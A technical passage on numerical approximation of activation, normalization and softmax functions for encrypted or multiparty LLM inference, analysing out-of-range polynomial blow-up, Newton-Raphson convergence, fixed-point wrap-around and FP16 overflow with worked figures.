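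If the error may be at most $2^{-12}$ of the largest value, degree 12 is enough for mean squares from 0.25 to 2.5. To also cover the token in Llama-2-7B with a mean square of about 1,230, the series needs degree 291. The minimax polynomial can meet the same bound with a somewhat lower degree, but it still needs a much higher degree for the wider interval than for the narrower one. In CKKS, degree 12 takes four multiplications in sequence and degree 291 takes nine, which must be done for every token.

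Real systems use polynomials of similar degree. With calibrated intervals and a tolerance of $2^{-12}$, the polynomials that Fan and colleagues fitted to Llama-3-8B had an average degree of 251 for the first RMSNorm in each layer, 214 for the second and 64 for SiLU. Loosening the SiLU tolerance to about 0.02 cut its average degree to 23. Loosening the RMSNorm tolerance to about 0.01 saved less than 2%, and it is riskier because the tolerance is an absolute error. The inverse square root of 1,230 is 0.0285, so an error of 0.01 would be 35% of the correct value.

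### Growth beyond the interval

None of these bounds covers an input outside the interval. To compare different intervals, map each one onto $[-1, 1]$, so that an input beyond the upper end has $x > 1$. The Chebyshev polynomial $T_d$ satisfies $T_d(\cos\theta) = \cos d\theta$, so it stays between −1 and 1 on the interval. For $x > 1$ it is

$$T_d(x) = \tfrac12\Big[\big(x+\sqrt{x^2-1}\big)^d + \big(x-\sqrt{x^2-1}\big)^d\Big].$$

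A polynomial of degree $d$ that stays within ±1 on the interval cannot exceed this value outside it. *Sketching and Streaming Entropy via Approximation Theory* (2008) calls this the extremal growth property. The table gives the resulting limits.

| Degree | $x = 1.01$ | $x = 1.05$ | $x = 1.2$ | $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 73 | 18,817 |
| 16 | 4.8 | 77 | 10,558 | 708 million |
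| 64 | 4,231 | 283 million | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³⁶ |

The higher a polynomial's degree, the less an input can safely overshoot the interval. *Algorithmic Polynomials* (2018) gives the lower bound $T_d(1+\delta) \ge 1 + d^2\delta$ for Chebyshev polynomials, so the growth becomes noticeable once the overshoot $\delta$ is comparable to $1/d^2$, which is about 0.02% for degree 64.

These are worst cases, and a polynomial fitted to a particular function usually grows less. Woo and colleagues fitted a degree-14 minimax polynomial to ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ and evaluated it at 1.5, where the correct answer is 1.5. The error was about 4,090, which is roughly 1% of the Chebyshev limit at that point (about 355,000) but still thousands of times the correct value.

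A degree-12 Legendre series for the inverse square root, fitted to mean squares from 0.25 to 2.5, returns about $7\times10^{35}$ instead of 0.0285 for a token whose mean square is 1,230. Widening the interval to 1,230 fixes that token, but the error then grows much faster past the new upper end. At 1% beyond its upper end, the degree-12 series is wrong by less than 0.001, while the degree-291 series for the wider interval returns a number near $-10^{19}$. A wider interval therefore makes failures rarer, but an input only slightly outside it can cause a huge error. This matters for Llama-2-7B because two sets of measurements imply peak mean squares that differ by about 30%.

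Far from the interval, the highest power of a degree-$d$ polynomial dominates, and the error grows like $|x|^d$. The errors at the two ends have opposite signs if $d$ is odd and the same sign if $d$ is even. *Approximations of the Sigmoid Function Beyond the Approximation Domains* (Uemura, Fukushima and Kiyomoto, 2025) compared seven ways of fitting a sigmoid and also found that the behaviour outside the interval depended on whether the degree was odd or even.

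### A quadratic in place of GELU

Low degree does not remove the problem. GELU is an activation function used in models such as BERT. It equals $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and it has almost the same shape as SiLU. Li, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *MPCFormer*, replaced it with

$$q(x) = 0.125x^2 + 0.25x + 0.5,$$

a formula that other researchers had fitted to ReLU. A quadratic needs very little communication under MPC. Between about −2.3 and 6.1 it stays within 0.63 of GELU, which is a crude fit, and Li and colleagues retrain the model to work with it.

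Compare it with a saturating lookup table that is accurate from −8 to 8 and returns its end values beyond that:

| Input | GELU | Quadratic | Saturating table |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | 1,225.5 | 0 |
| −20 | 0 | 45.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.875 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 20 | 55.5 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,275.5 | 8 |

Negative inputs do the most damage. GELU maps strongly negative inputs to nearly zero, but the quadratic turns −20 into 45.5, nearly as large as its output for +20. Inputs of this size occur in current models. For example, SiLU inputs in Qwen3-8B go beyond ±100.

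The MPCFormer substitute for softmax has a similar flaw. It replaces $e^{x}$ with $(x+c)^2$ for a constant $c$ and then divides by the sum. With $c = 5$, a score of 0 becomes 25 and a score of −20 becomes 225. Softmax would give the token scoring −20 about two billionths of the weight of the token scoring 0, but the quadratic gives it nine times the weight of that token.

### Tables that saturate

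How well saturation works depends on the function's tail. A sigmoid levels off, so a table that ends at 8 returns 0.99966 for every larger input, and its error never exceeds 0.00034. SiLU keeps rising for positive inputs, so the same table range gives an error of about $x - 8$ above 8, which is 12 at an input of 20 and 92 at 100. This error is large for the affected value, but it grows linearly, much more slowly than a polynomial's. Extending the last segment as a straight line, or returning $x$ itself as *TriGen* does, removes nearly all of the error.

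A lookup table for the inverse square root that saturates at the end of its interval can cause large errors in RMSNorm, even though the function levels off toward zero. If the table ends at a mean square of 2.5, it returns 0.632 for 1,230 instead of 0.0285. The absolute error is only 0.6, but RMSNorm multiplies this output by the outlier. A coordinate of 2,244 becomes about 1,420 instead of 64, and the whole normalized vector is 22 times too long. In general, the vector is too long by a factor of $\sqrt{x/b}$, where $x$ is the mean square and $b$ is the end of the table.

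Extending the last segment works well for SiLU but makes the approximation of the inverse square root worse. The curve slopes downward at $b$, and a straight line continuing from there with the same slope crosses zero at $3b$. Beyond that point the table returns a negative number, which reverses the direction of the token's vector.

### Choosing between a wide and a narrow interval

With a fixed budget of multiplications, a wide interval makes every ordinary input less accurate, and a narrow one fails on rare inputs. Woo and colleagues treat the choice as an optimization. They assume that something clips inputs to $[-t, t]$ before the polynomial receives them, and estimate the mean squared error as

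$$\tfrac12 E_d(t)^2 \Pr(|X|\le t) + \text{(clipping error outside)}.$$

The factor of one half appears because the minimax error oscillates between its extremes roughly like a cosine, and the square of a cosine averages one half. A larger $t$ raises the first term and lowers the second.

For a degree-15 polynomial approximating ReLU on normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 1, the best limit is only about 3.2. The mean squared error is $1.65\times10^{-2}$ with a limit of 20 and no clipping, and $5.9\times10^{-4}$ with ideal clipping at 3.2. For GELU, the error falls from $1.57\times10^{-2}$ to $3.5\times10^{-7}$ with ideal clipping at 4.6.

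Choosing an approximation to minimize average error over a normal distribution suits activations that follow a bell curve, but massive activations do not. In a normal distribution with a typical size of 0.5, a value of 2,244 would practically never occur, so the optimization would give it no weight. Even with the true distribution, a few outliers among tens of thousands of values would barely affect the average, although setting those few to zero in Llama-2-7B destroys its predictions. Approximations of functions that read the raw residual stream therefore need a separate accuracy requirement for the rarest inputs.

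### Piecewise fits and comparisons

A designer can split the input range into segments, fit a low-degree polynomial to each, and use simple formulas for the tails. The program must then compare each input with the segment boundaries. In the MPC system that Li and colleagues used, a comparison takes seven rounds of messages, a multiplication takes one, and an addition takes none. One comparison therefore takes as many rounds as evaluating a polynomial of degree 64, which needs seven multiplications in sequence. The program can compare an input with several boundaries at the same time, but each comparison adds traffic.

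Under CKKS, a comparison uses a polynomial approximation of the sign function, which is hard to fit because it jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. *Efficient Homomorphic Comparison Methods with Optimal Complexity* reports that an earlier iterative method took more than 20 minutes for one comparison of 16-bit integers, and proposes chains of polynomials as a faster replacement. These chains also work only within an input interval, so if an outlier falls outside it, the comparison fails before the program can choose a segment. Fan and colleagues avoid comparisons altogether.

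### Domain extension

Domain-extension polynomials imitate clipping with additions and multiplications alone. Cheon, Kim and Park (2022), in *Efficient Homomorphic Evaluation on Large Intervals*, introduced them, and the simplest version is a cubic. For a fit that is accurate on $[-t, t]$, the cubic is

$$B_t(x) = x - \frac{4x^3}{27t^2}.$$

Near zero, the cubic term is tiny, so $B_t(x)$ is almost $x$. The curve rises to $t$ at $x = 1.5t$ and then falls, returning to zero at about $2.6t$. Every input of magnitude up to $2.5t$ therefore lands inside $[-t, t]$. To cover a wider range, the program first applies copies of the cubic at larger scales.

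Suppose a sigmoid fit is accurate on $[-8, 8]$. Three cubics, with $t$ set to 50, 20 and 8 in that order, extend it to $[-125, 125]$:

- An input of 3 comes out as 2.93, so ordinary values shift slightly.
- An input of 100 comes out as 6.7. The sigmoid of 6.7 is 0.9988, close to the correct value of 1.
- An input of 200 comes out as about −920 million, because it lies outside the extended range.

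Each cubic takes two multiplications in sequence, so this extension adds six. Widening the range by a factor of $K$ takes a number of operations proportional to $\log K$, whereas Cheon and colleagues estimate that a direct minimax fit on $[-R, R]$ needs at least on the order of $\sqrt R$ multiplications. They used the extension method to train a classifier with a sigmoid accurate on $[-7683, 7683]$. *CryptoUNets* (2025) uses it for a sigmoid on $[-64, 64]$ in encrypted medical image analysis.

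Woo and colleagues measured how much accuracy the cubics lose compared with ideal clipping. These are their mean squared errors for normally distributed inputs, where the cubics extend the fit to at least 20 standard deviations:

| Function | One degree-15 fit on $[-20, 20]$ | Ideal clipping | Cubic extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.65 × 10⁻² | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| GELU | 1.57 × 10⁻² | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
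| Sigmoid | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The extension beats the single fit in every row, but it also uses more computation, as Woo and colleagues point out. For GELU, a degree-15 polynomial needs four sequential multiplications, and the extension's two cubics add four more. A single polynomial could reach a degree of up to 255 with those eight multiplications, so the extension's advantage at equal depth is smaller than the table shows.

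The method works best for sigmoid-like functions, a limit that *A Simple Solution for Homomorphic Evaluation on Large Intervals* (Chiang, 2024) also mentions. When it is applied directly to SiLU, the error grows linearly, as it does with a saturating table. But SiLU is $x$ times a sigmoid, so a program can extend only the sigmoid and multiply the result by the original input, which adds one multiplication. In the example above, an input of 100 then gives 99.9 and an input of −100 gives about −0.12.

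Softmax needs more care because it depends on differences between scores. If clipping turns scores of 30 and 20 both into 8, the two tokens get equal weight, although the first should get about 22,000 times as much as the second. *HETAL* (2024), a method for training classifiers on encrypted data, found that softmax inputs grew during training until they left the range of earlier approximations. Applying domain extension directly did not always work, so HETAL normalizes the inputs first. Subtracting the maximum first would turn the two scores into 0 and −10, and clipping at −8 would then change only a weight that is already tiny.

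Domain extension does not rescue the inverse square root in RMSNorm, since even perfect clipping gives a normalized vector that is too long.

### Composed polynomials

Feeding the output of one polynomial into another multiplies their degrees but only adds their depths. *Optimized Layerwise Approximation for Efficient Private Inference on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Lee, Lee et al., 2023) describes an earlier system that replaced ReLU with a chain of polynomials of degree 15, 15 and 27, for a total degree of 6,075. A single polynomial of that degree would need about as many multiplications in sequence, roughly 13, but many more in total. Chiang gives a smaller example, $((x^2+1)^2+3)^2$, which has degree 8 and takes three multiplications.

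The saving applies only to functions that a chain of short polynomials can approximate well, such as the sign function. The depth is still large, and Lee and colleagues attribute much of the earlier system's running time to the bootstrapping it requires. A chain also compounds an overshoot, because each polynomial's output becomes the next one's input. In the example above, the first cubic turned 200 into −274, the second turned that into about 7,350, and the third turned that into −920 million.

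A Fourier series, a sum of sines and cosines, avoids this growth because it repeats outside its interval, an advantage Chiang notes. Its output can still be wrong. A series for SiLU with a period of 48, fitted to inputs from −24 to 24, returns about 1.8 instead of 50 for an input of 50, because 50 is one period above 2. CKKS also has to compute the sines and cosines with polynomials, so the output stays bounded only while the inputs to those polynomials are in range.

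Lee and colleagues reduce computation by choosing the polynomial degree separately for each layer. They fit each polynomial to a normal approximation of that layer's input distribution and use more computation in the layers where errors most affect the result. In two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, this made encrypted inference about three times as fast as the earlier system. This kind of least-squares fit does not bound the error at any single input, and a normal distribution gives almost no weight to the most extreme values.

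## Calculation: when iterative methods and number formats stop working

MPC programs usually compute reciprocals and inverse square roots by Newton-Raphson iteration. The range of inputs on which the iteration works depends on its starting guess and number of steps, whereas the designer of a polynomial or table chooses the interval explicitly. Number formats add another limit, because each has a largest value it can hold.

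### Where Newton-Raphson converges

The update for the inverse square root of $x$ is $y \leftarrow \tfrac12 y(3 - xy^2)$, and the right answer is $1/\sqrt x$. The ratio of the guess to the right answer is therefore $r = y\sqrt x$. Multiplying the update by $\sqrt x$ gives

$$r \leftarrow \tfrac12\, r\,(3 - r^2).$$

The input has dropped out, so the outcome depends only on the starting ratio. The right answer is $r = 1$, and near it the error shrinks very fast:

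$$1 - r_{\text{new}} = \tfrac12 (1-r)^2 (2+r).$$

An error of 1% becomes 0.015% after one step. For a positive guess, the starting ratio decides what happens:

- Between 0 and $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73), the ratio stays positive and converges to 1.
- Between $\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt5$ (about 2.24), the factor $3 - r^2$ is negative, so the sign flips. The magnitude shrinks until it falls below $\sqrt3$, and the result then settles at 1 or −1, depending on the number of flips.
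- Above $\sqrt5$, the magnitude grows at every step and soon grows roughly as its own cube.

Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, used CrypTen as the baseline for their own MPC system. They set its starting guess to 0.02 for every input and ran 11 steps. With that guess the ratio reaches $\sqrt3$ at $x = 7{,}500$ and $\sqrt5$ at $x = 12{,}500$. In exact arithmetic, the 11 steps give:

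| Input $x$ | Right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 316 | 1.73 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.44 |
| 1,230 | 0.0285 | 0.0285 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 12,000 | 0.0091 | 0.0091 |
| 20,000 | 0.0071 | a negative number with over 40,000 digits |

For an input of 10,000, the first step gives $0.02 \times (3 - 4)/2 = -0.01$. The remaining ten steps stay there, because −0.01 also solves the iteration's equation. RMSNorm would then return a vector of the right length pointing the opposite way. At 12,000 the sign flips twice, and the iteration reaches the right answer by luck. At 20,000 the first three steps give −0.05, 1.175 and about −16,221.

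Inputs of this size are realistic. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a single outlier of 6,400 is enough to make the mean square 10,000. Four of the seven models in the earlier table of maxima exceeded 20,000 in one coordinate.

Very small inputs cause a milder failure, in which the iteration ends before the guess gets close to the answer. While $r$ is small, $r^2$ is negligible, so each step only multiplies the guess by about 1.5. Eleven steps multiply it by about 86, from 0.02 to 1.73. For an input of 0.00001, that is still about 180 times too small.

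With this guess and 11 steps, the error stays below 0.1% for inputs between about 2.4 and 7,400, a factor of about 3,000. Mean squares of 0.25 and 1,230 differ by a factor of about 4,900, so no single rescaling can bring both into that range. Zhao and Fang describe the setting as precise, but its precision may depend on how the program scales its inputs. Their algorithm for RMSNorm adds up the squares without dividing by the length of the vector, which would turn 0.25 into 1,024 and 1,230 into about 5 million.

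CrypTen's default settings are accurate over a narrower range of inputs. They use three steps and an initial guess computed from the input with an approximate exponential. Zhao and Fang found that the error is below 0.1% only for inputs from 0.1 to 145.6. To reach that accuracy in three steps, the initial guess must be between about 68% and 129% of the right answer. Zhao and Fang also measured values from $10^{-5}$ to $10^3$ at the normalization layers of Llama-2-7B. The token mean square of 1,230 is more than eight times the upper limit of 145.6.

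One fixed starting guess could cover every value from $10^{-5}$ to 1,230, but it would need about 25 steps. Each extra step lowers the bottom of the range by a factor of 2.25, so the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest values. Protocols that first narrow the range can stop after two steps.

### Rescaling the input

Knott, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *CrypTen* that simple identities can move an approximation's working range. For any positive constant $a$, the reciprocal satisfies $x^{-1} = a(ax)^{-1}$ and the inverse square root satisfies $x^{-1/2} = \sqrt a\,(ax)^{-1/2}$. Choosing $a = 0.1$ moves the default range of 0.1 to 145.6 up to 1 to 1,456, but does not widen it, because the ratio between its ends stays the same.

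CKKS programs use the same technique. *HE-DAP* (2026) describes CryptoInvSqrt, which computes the starting guess with a Chebyshev polynomial and then applies the Newton-Raphson update. It works correctly only for inputs in $[0, 1]$, so the program must first divide by a constant large enough for every input. If an input is still above 1 after the division, the polynomial returns a bad guess, and if that guess is more than $\sqrt5$ times the right answer, the iteration increases the error further.

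A scaling constant that is larger than necessary also slows convergence. *Cachemir* scales the inputs of its normalization layers into $(0, 1)$ and deliberately puts the upper end close to 1. It computes reciprocals with Goldschmidt's algorithm, which in its basic form gives the same values as Newton-Raphson started from a guess of 1. For an input $x$, the relative error after $n$ steps is then $(1-x)^{2^n}$, so an input of 0.001 needs 13 steps to come within 0.1% of the right answer. Doubling the scaling constant for safety reduces that input to 0.0005, which needs 14 steps.

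### The reciprocal and the exponential

Softmax needs a reciprocal because it divides by a sum of exponentials. CrypTen's update is $y \leftarrow y(2 - xy)$, and with $r = xy$ it becomes

$$1 - r_{\text{new}} = (1 - r)^2.$$

The error squares at each step, so it shrinks to zero if $r$ starts between 0 and 2 and grows without limit if $r$ starts above 2. Knott and colleagues state the convergence condition in terms of the initial guess, as $0 < y_0 < 2/x$. The inverse square root iteration can converge to a value with the wrong sign from some starting points, but the reciprocal iteration always diverges to minus infinity when $r$ starts above 2.

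CrypTen's default starting guess for $1/x$ is $y_0 = 3e^{0.5-x} + 0.003$. The iteration converges when $xy_0$, the ratio of the guess to the true value, is between 0 and 2. For small inputs this ratio peaks at about 1.82, near $x = 1$. For large inputs the exponential is close to zero and the guess is about 0.003, so the iteration converges only up to about $x = 667$. At $x = 1{,}000$ the ratio starts at 3, and after five steps the result is about −4.3 million instead of 0.001.

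In softmax, the reciprocal can go out of range when no score is much larger than the others. After the program subtracts the maximum score, the largest exponential is 1, so the sum of the exponentials lies between 1 and the number of tokens. A head that gives nearly equal scores to 1,000 tokens has a sum near 1,000, which is out of range for the default guess. If an attention sink takes half of the attention, the sum is only 2. Removing sinks from a model could therefore push the reciprocal of the sum out of range on long texts, unless the engineer also changes the guess, which CrypTen allows.

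The sigmoid inside SiLU is safer because its denominator is bounded. CrypTen computes $1/(1 + e^{-|x|})$, whose denominator always lies between 1 and 2, and uses 0.75 as the initial guess for the reciprocal. The ratio of this guess to the true value is between 0.75 and 1.5, and four steps bring the error below 0.002%. For negative $x$, the program subtracts the result from 1.

All of this assumes that the exponential is accurate. For inputs of moderate size, CrypTen's formula, $(1 + x/256)^{256}$, gives about $e^{-x^2/512}$ times the true value. At −10 the result is 18% too small, which is harmless because the true value is nearly zero. At 10 the result is about 18,200 instead of 22,026.

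The formula fails less obviously for strongly negative inputs. The base $1 + x/256$ is zero at −256 and negative below that. The even power makes the result positive again, so the curve is symmetric around −256. An input of −512 gives exactly 1, the same as an input of 0, and an input of −600 gives about $7\times10^{32}$. Scores in Llama-2-7B do not get near these values, but masked scores may, because attention masks commonly block a token by adding a very large negative number to its score.

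*PUMA* (2023), an MPC system that ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, uses the same kind of formula but returns 0 for inputs below a chosen threshold, as BumbleBee does. PUMA also subtracts a small positive number, such as $10^{-6}$, along with the maximum, so that every input is strictly negative.

CrypTen's ranges are listed below. Zhao and Fang measured the range for the inverse square root, Knott and colleagues state those for the logarithm and the error function, and the other two follow from the formulas above.

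| Function | Default method | Inputs it handles |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse square root | Newton-Raphson, 3 steps | 0.1 to 145.6 |
| Reciprocal | Newton-Raphson from $3e^{0.5-x} + 0.003$ | 0 to about 667, slowly near 0 |
| Exponential | 8 squarings | about −505 to 0, with an error of at most 0.001 |
| Logarithm | 3 steps of a higher-order iteration | 0.0001 to 100 |
| Error function | series with terms up to $x^{17}$ | magnitudes up to about 1 |

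GELU uses the error function through $\Phi(x) = \tfrac12(1 + \mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2))$. At an argument of 3, which corresponds to a GELU input of about 4.2, the series returns 104 instead of 1.

### Wrap-around in fixed-point shares

MPC programs store a real number as an integer by multiplying it by a power of two (the scale) and rounding. The parties hold shares that add up to this integer modulo $Q$. If $Q = 2^{64}$ and the scale is $2^{16}$, the format holds real numbers up to about $1.4\times10^{14}$ in magnitude. A larger number wraps around to the other end of the range with the wrong sign, without any error signal.

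Multiplication lowers the limit. The product of two stored numbers is scaled by $2^{16}$ twice, so the real product must stay below $2^{31}$, about 2.1 billion, until the program removes one of those factors. The largest activation that RMSNorm can square in this format is therefore about 46,340. The square of 696,320, the highest value in the survey of open models, would overflow to −469,762,048. A negative number has no real inverse square root, and given one, the Newton-Raphson update multiplies the guess by at least 1.5 at every step.

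Because of wrap-around, a diverging iteration can also return an arbitrary number that looks plausible. For the input of 20,000 above, the fourth step already needs a product far beyond $2^{31}$, so the final result could be anywhere in the format's range. CrypTen's formula for the exponential passes the same limit at an input of about 22.

Truncation, the step that removes the extra factor of $2^{16}$, can itself fail. In the simplest method, each party divides its own share. Knott and colleagues explain that this fails when the sum of the shares wraps around $Q$, which with two parties happens with probability $x/Q$, where $x$ is the stored integer. They add that many MPC systems treat this probability as negligible.

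Truncation rarely fails on ordinary activations. For the square of 0.5, it fails about once in 17 billion truncations. The square of 2,244 is about 5 million, and with the scale applied twice, truncating it fails about once in 850 times. Each failure shifts the result by $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. An outlier of roughly this size reaches 58 of the 65 normalization steps in Llama-2-7B, so if the program truncates each square separately, about one run in 15 would contain at least one failure. CrypTen's method for more than two parties counts most of the wraps and corrects for them, but it skips one term that is hard to compute, so its error probability has the same form.

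*Curl*, by Santos, Mouris and colleagues, describes truncation protocols that remove this problem, provided the format has one bit to spare beyond the largest value. Zhao and Fang used Curl's truncation in their CrypTen baseline, although the reason they give is a security flaw in CrypTen's original truncation. Curl also replaces CrypTen's approximations with compressed lookup tables.

Fixed-point numbers also lose relative accuracy when they are very small. *Divisions and Square Roots with Tight Error Analysis from Newton–Raphson Iteration* analyses these iterations in secure fixed-point arithmetic and states errors in absolute terms because of the format. With a scale of $2^{16}$, neighbouring numbers are about 0.000015 apart. The inverse square root of 1,230 is 0.0285, so rounding changes it by at most 0.03%. The inverse square root of 100 million is 0.0001, so rounding can change it by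 almost 8%, even if the iteration converged perfectly.

### The bootstrapping interval

To keep values within the $[-1, 1]$ range that CKKS bootstrapping expects, Park and colleagues estimate a bound $\beta$ for each position from sample runs, divide by it before bootstrapping and multiply by it afterwards. The multiplication enlarges the bootstrapping error too, so the result loses $\log_2\beta$ bits of absolute precision. If a value $x$ exceeds its bound, the loss grows to

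$$\log_2\beta + 2\log_2\frac{|x|}{\beta}\ \text{ bits}.$$

With a bound of 8, a value in range loses 3 bits, a value of 16 loses 5, and a value of 80 loses about 9.6. A high-degree polynomial is far more sensitive, and an overshoot of 1% can produce an error of $10^{19}$. The factor of 2 appears because bootstrapping replaces a modular reduction with a sine function, and the mismatch between the two grows quadratically. The formula suits only modest overshoots, because a sine eventually turns back down, and a value far enough outside the bound would come back wrong, not just imprecise.

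A wide bound reduces precision even if no value exceeds it. Park and colleagues aim for errors of about $2^{-12}$. With a bound of 2,244, the loss would be 11.1 bits, so bootstrapping would need about 23 bits of precision to meet the target. That is possible but much slower, which is one reason they shrink the outliers first.

Overflow in CKKS is also a practical concern outside language models. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) shows that existing CKKS-based networks are vulnerable to it and proposes a way to build networks that provably do not overflow on any permitted input.

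### Overflow in half precision

Ordinary hardware has the same kind of limit when it uses short floating-point formats. *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (2025) lists the limits and rounding errors of the common ones:

| Format | Largest value | Relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 (8 bits) | 448 | 6.25% |
| FP16, or half precision | 65,504 | 0.049% |
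| BF16 (16 bits) | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | 0.39% |
| FP32 | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | 0.000006% |

In FP16, a result that is too large usually becomes infinity. Later steps then divide infinity by infinity or multiply it by zero, which gives NaN ("not a number"). Any further arithmetic with NaN also gives NaN.

RMSNorm can overflow in FP16 even when every activation is far below the format's limit of 65,504, because it squares each activation and the square of any number above about 256 exceeds that limit. If a program computed all of RMSNorm in FP16, the outlier of 2,244 in Llama-2-7B would make the sum of squares infinite and the inverse square root zero, so every coordinate of that token would become zero. If the outlier itself had already overflowed to infinity, its coordinate would be infinity times zero, which is NaN.

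Unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning models, found that activations in Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters exceed 65,504, the largest finite number FP16 can represent. On older graphics cards that accelerate FP16 but not BF16, such as Nvidia's T4 and V100, activations and gradients became infinite. The workaround in Unsloth's *Gemma 3* guide keeps the activations in BF16, converts them to FP16 only for matrix multiplications, and computes the normalization layers in FP32.

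The failure can go unnoticed. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) reports running three 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models in FP16. All 1,444 sentence probabilities were NaN, and the software raised no error. A program that only compared the scores would have marked every answer wrong. The researchers switched those models to FP32.

Software for some hardware saturates on overflow instead of returning infinity, which can make the overflow even harder to spot. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) reports tests of two vision models, DINOv2-L and DINOv3-L, on an edge device. Activations reached 356,409 in the last three blocks of DINOv2-L, but only 87 in the three blocks before them. DINOv3-L reached 155,118. Rebuilding any one of the four parts of DINOv3-L in FP16 made the model give all 1,882 test images the same output.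 DINOv2-L needed FP32 only in its last part, so the location of the outliers determined how much of each model could run in FP16, the faster format.

Clamping takes less computation, but it doesn't suit every model. *Orion* (2026) traced one cause of failed training runs on Apple's Neural Engine, a chip that computes in FP16, to activations that overflowed to infinity and became NaN in softmax. It limits activations to ±65,504 before softmax and normalization, which leaves values already in range unchanged. In a model like Gemma 3, however, clamping would shrink an outlier of 696,320 by a factor of more than ten. After normalization, the token's ordinary coordinates would be about ten times too large, the same distortion that clipping causes at lower limits.

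Many models never come close to the FP16 limit of 65,504. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a largest value below 1,024 in its tests and proposes moving matrix multiplications from BF16 to FP16 to gain precision. Matrix multiplications mostly read normalized vectors, which may partly explain why their values are smaller than those in the residual stream. They can still overflow, and *PASA* identifies the product of queries and keys as the most likely place for this inside attention. With heads of size 128, query and key entries of about 23 with matching signs are enough to exceed the limit.

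BF16 avoids overflow by giving up precision, so it rounds large outliers coarsely. Between 524,288 and 1,048,576, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 4,096 apart. If a program adds 2,000 to a coordinate that holds 696,320, the sum rounds back to 696,320 and the update is lost.

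## Simulated approximations: how errors spread from layer to layer

When a program approximates every normalization, softmax and SiLU in a model, the error from one function becomes part of the input to the next. To study the combined effect, researchers usually run the model unencrypted, add artificial errors or replace the functions with polynomials, and compare its predictions with those of the exact model.

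### Inside the interval, errors add up

Write $h_\ell$ for the vector that enters layer $\ell$ of the exact model, $\hat h_\ell$ for the same vector in the approximated model, and $e_\ell$ for the length of their difference. Suppose the approximations in a layer add an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the exact layer enlarges an existing difference by a factor of at most $K$. Then

$$e_{\ell+1} \le K e_\ell + \varepsilon.$$

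Starting from zero, the error after 32 layers is at most $32\varepsilon$ if $K = 1$, about $201\varepsilon$ if $K = 1.1$ and about $9.7\varepsilon$ if $K = 0.9$. These are worst cases, in which all the errors point the same way. Independent random errors partly cancel, so with $K = 1$ they typically add up to about $\sqrt{32}\,\varepsilon$, or $5.7\varepsilon$.

The recursion holds only while every input stays in range, and the accumulated error can push an input out of range. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* notes that engineers often measure the ranges on the exact network, although the approximated network's inputs differ slightly. Its proposed method allows for the errors of all earlier layers when computing each layer's interval.

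### Tests with small errors

Park and colleagues tested how much error Llama models tolerate by running them in a simulator that uses fixed-point arithmetic and adds noise like that of CKKS. At a precision of $2^{-12}$, perplexity was 5.49 for Llama-2-7B and 6.13 for Llama-3-8B, the same as in ordinary half precision. At $2^{-9}$, which allows errors eight times as large, it rose to 5.51 and 6.33. Park and colleagues had already shrunk the outliers with prefix tokens and rotation, so the result may not hold for unmodified models.

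Fan and colleagues measured how much error Llama-3-8B could tolerate. In all 32 layers, they added a random number between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ to each output of the inverse square root, the exponential in softmax and SiLU. The largest $\tau$ that kept the rise in perplexity within 0.001 was about 0.0023, or nine times $2^{-12}$. Allowing a rise fifty times as large, 0.05, increased this limit by only 26%, to 0.0028, so perplexity rises rather abruptly once $\tau$ exceeds about 0.0023.

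They then raised the error limit for one function at a time while keeping random errors in the others. They began with SiLU, where a lower polynomial degree saves the most computation, and ended with softmax. The final limits were 0.020 for SiLU, 0.0099 for both RMSNorms and 0.0031 for the exponential. A different order could give different limits, because raising one function's limit leaves less margin for the rest. The search also had preset ceilings, and the values just below 0.02 and 0.01 suggest that SiLU and RMSNorm reached them, so the model might tolerate larger errors in those functions.

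Real polynomials raised perplexity more than expected from the test with random errors, from 12.67 to 12.79. This rise of about 0.12 is over a hundred times the 0.001 that Fan and colleagues had allowed in the search. It was about the same with the relaxed limits and with a strict limit of $2^{-12}$ for every function, so the size of the permitted error does not explain it. Polynomial errors may repeat in the same direction instead of cancelling, or some inputs may have fallen outside their approximation intervals. The random-error test also skipped some steps inside softmax. Fan and colleagues did not separate these possible causes, but they warn that random errors are only a proxy.

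The comparison used eight texts of 128 tokens each, which gave 1,016 predictions. It therefore included only eight first tokens, where Llama's largest outliers usually occur, and could easily have missed a rare out-of-range input.

Fine-grained lookup tables can do better than these polynomials. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves to a user that a server ran a model correctly. Replacing the nonlinear functions of two GPT-2 models with 16-bit tables changed their perplexity by less than 0.01%. On one test set, the smaller model's perplexity was 29.41 with and without the tables.

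### Outside the interval, errors feed on themselves

Li and colleagues replace GELU with the quadratic $0.125x^2 + 0.25x + 0.5$, whose error can grow quickly. The table shows the result of applying it three times in a row, as if a value passed through three layers without weights or normalization.

| Starting value | GELU, three times | Quadratic, once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
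| 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 55.5 | 399 | 20,041 |
| −20 | 0 | 45.5 | 271 | 9,225 |

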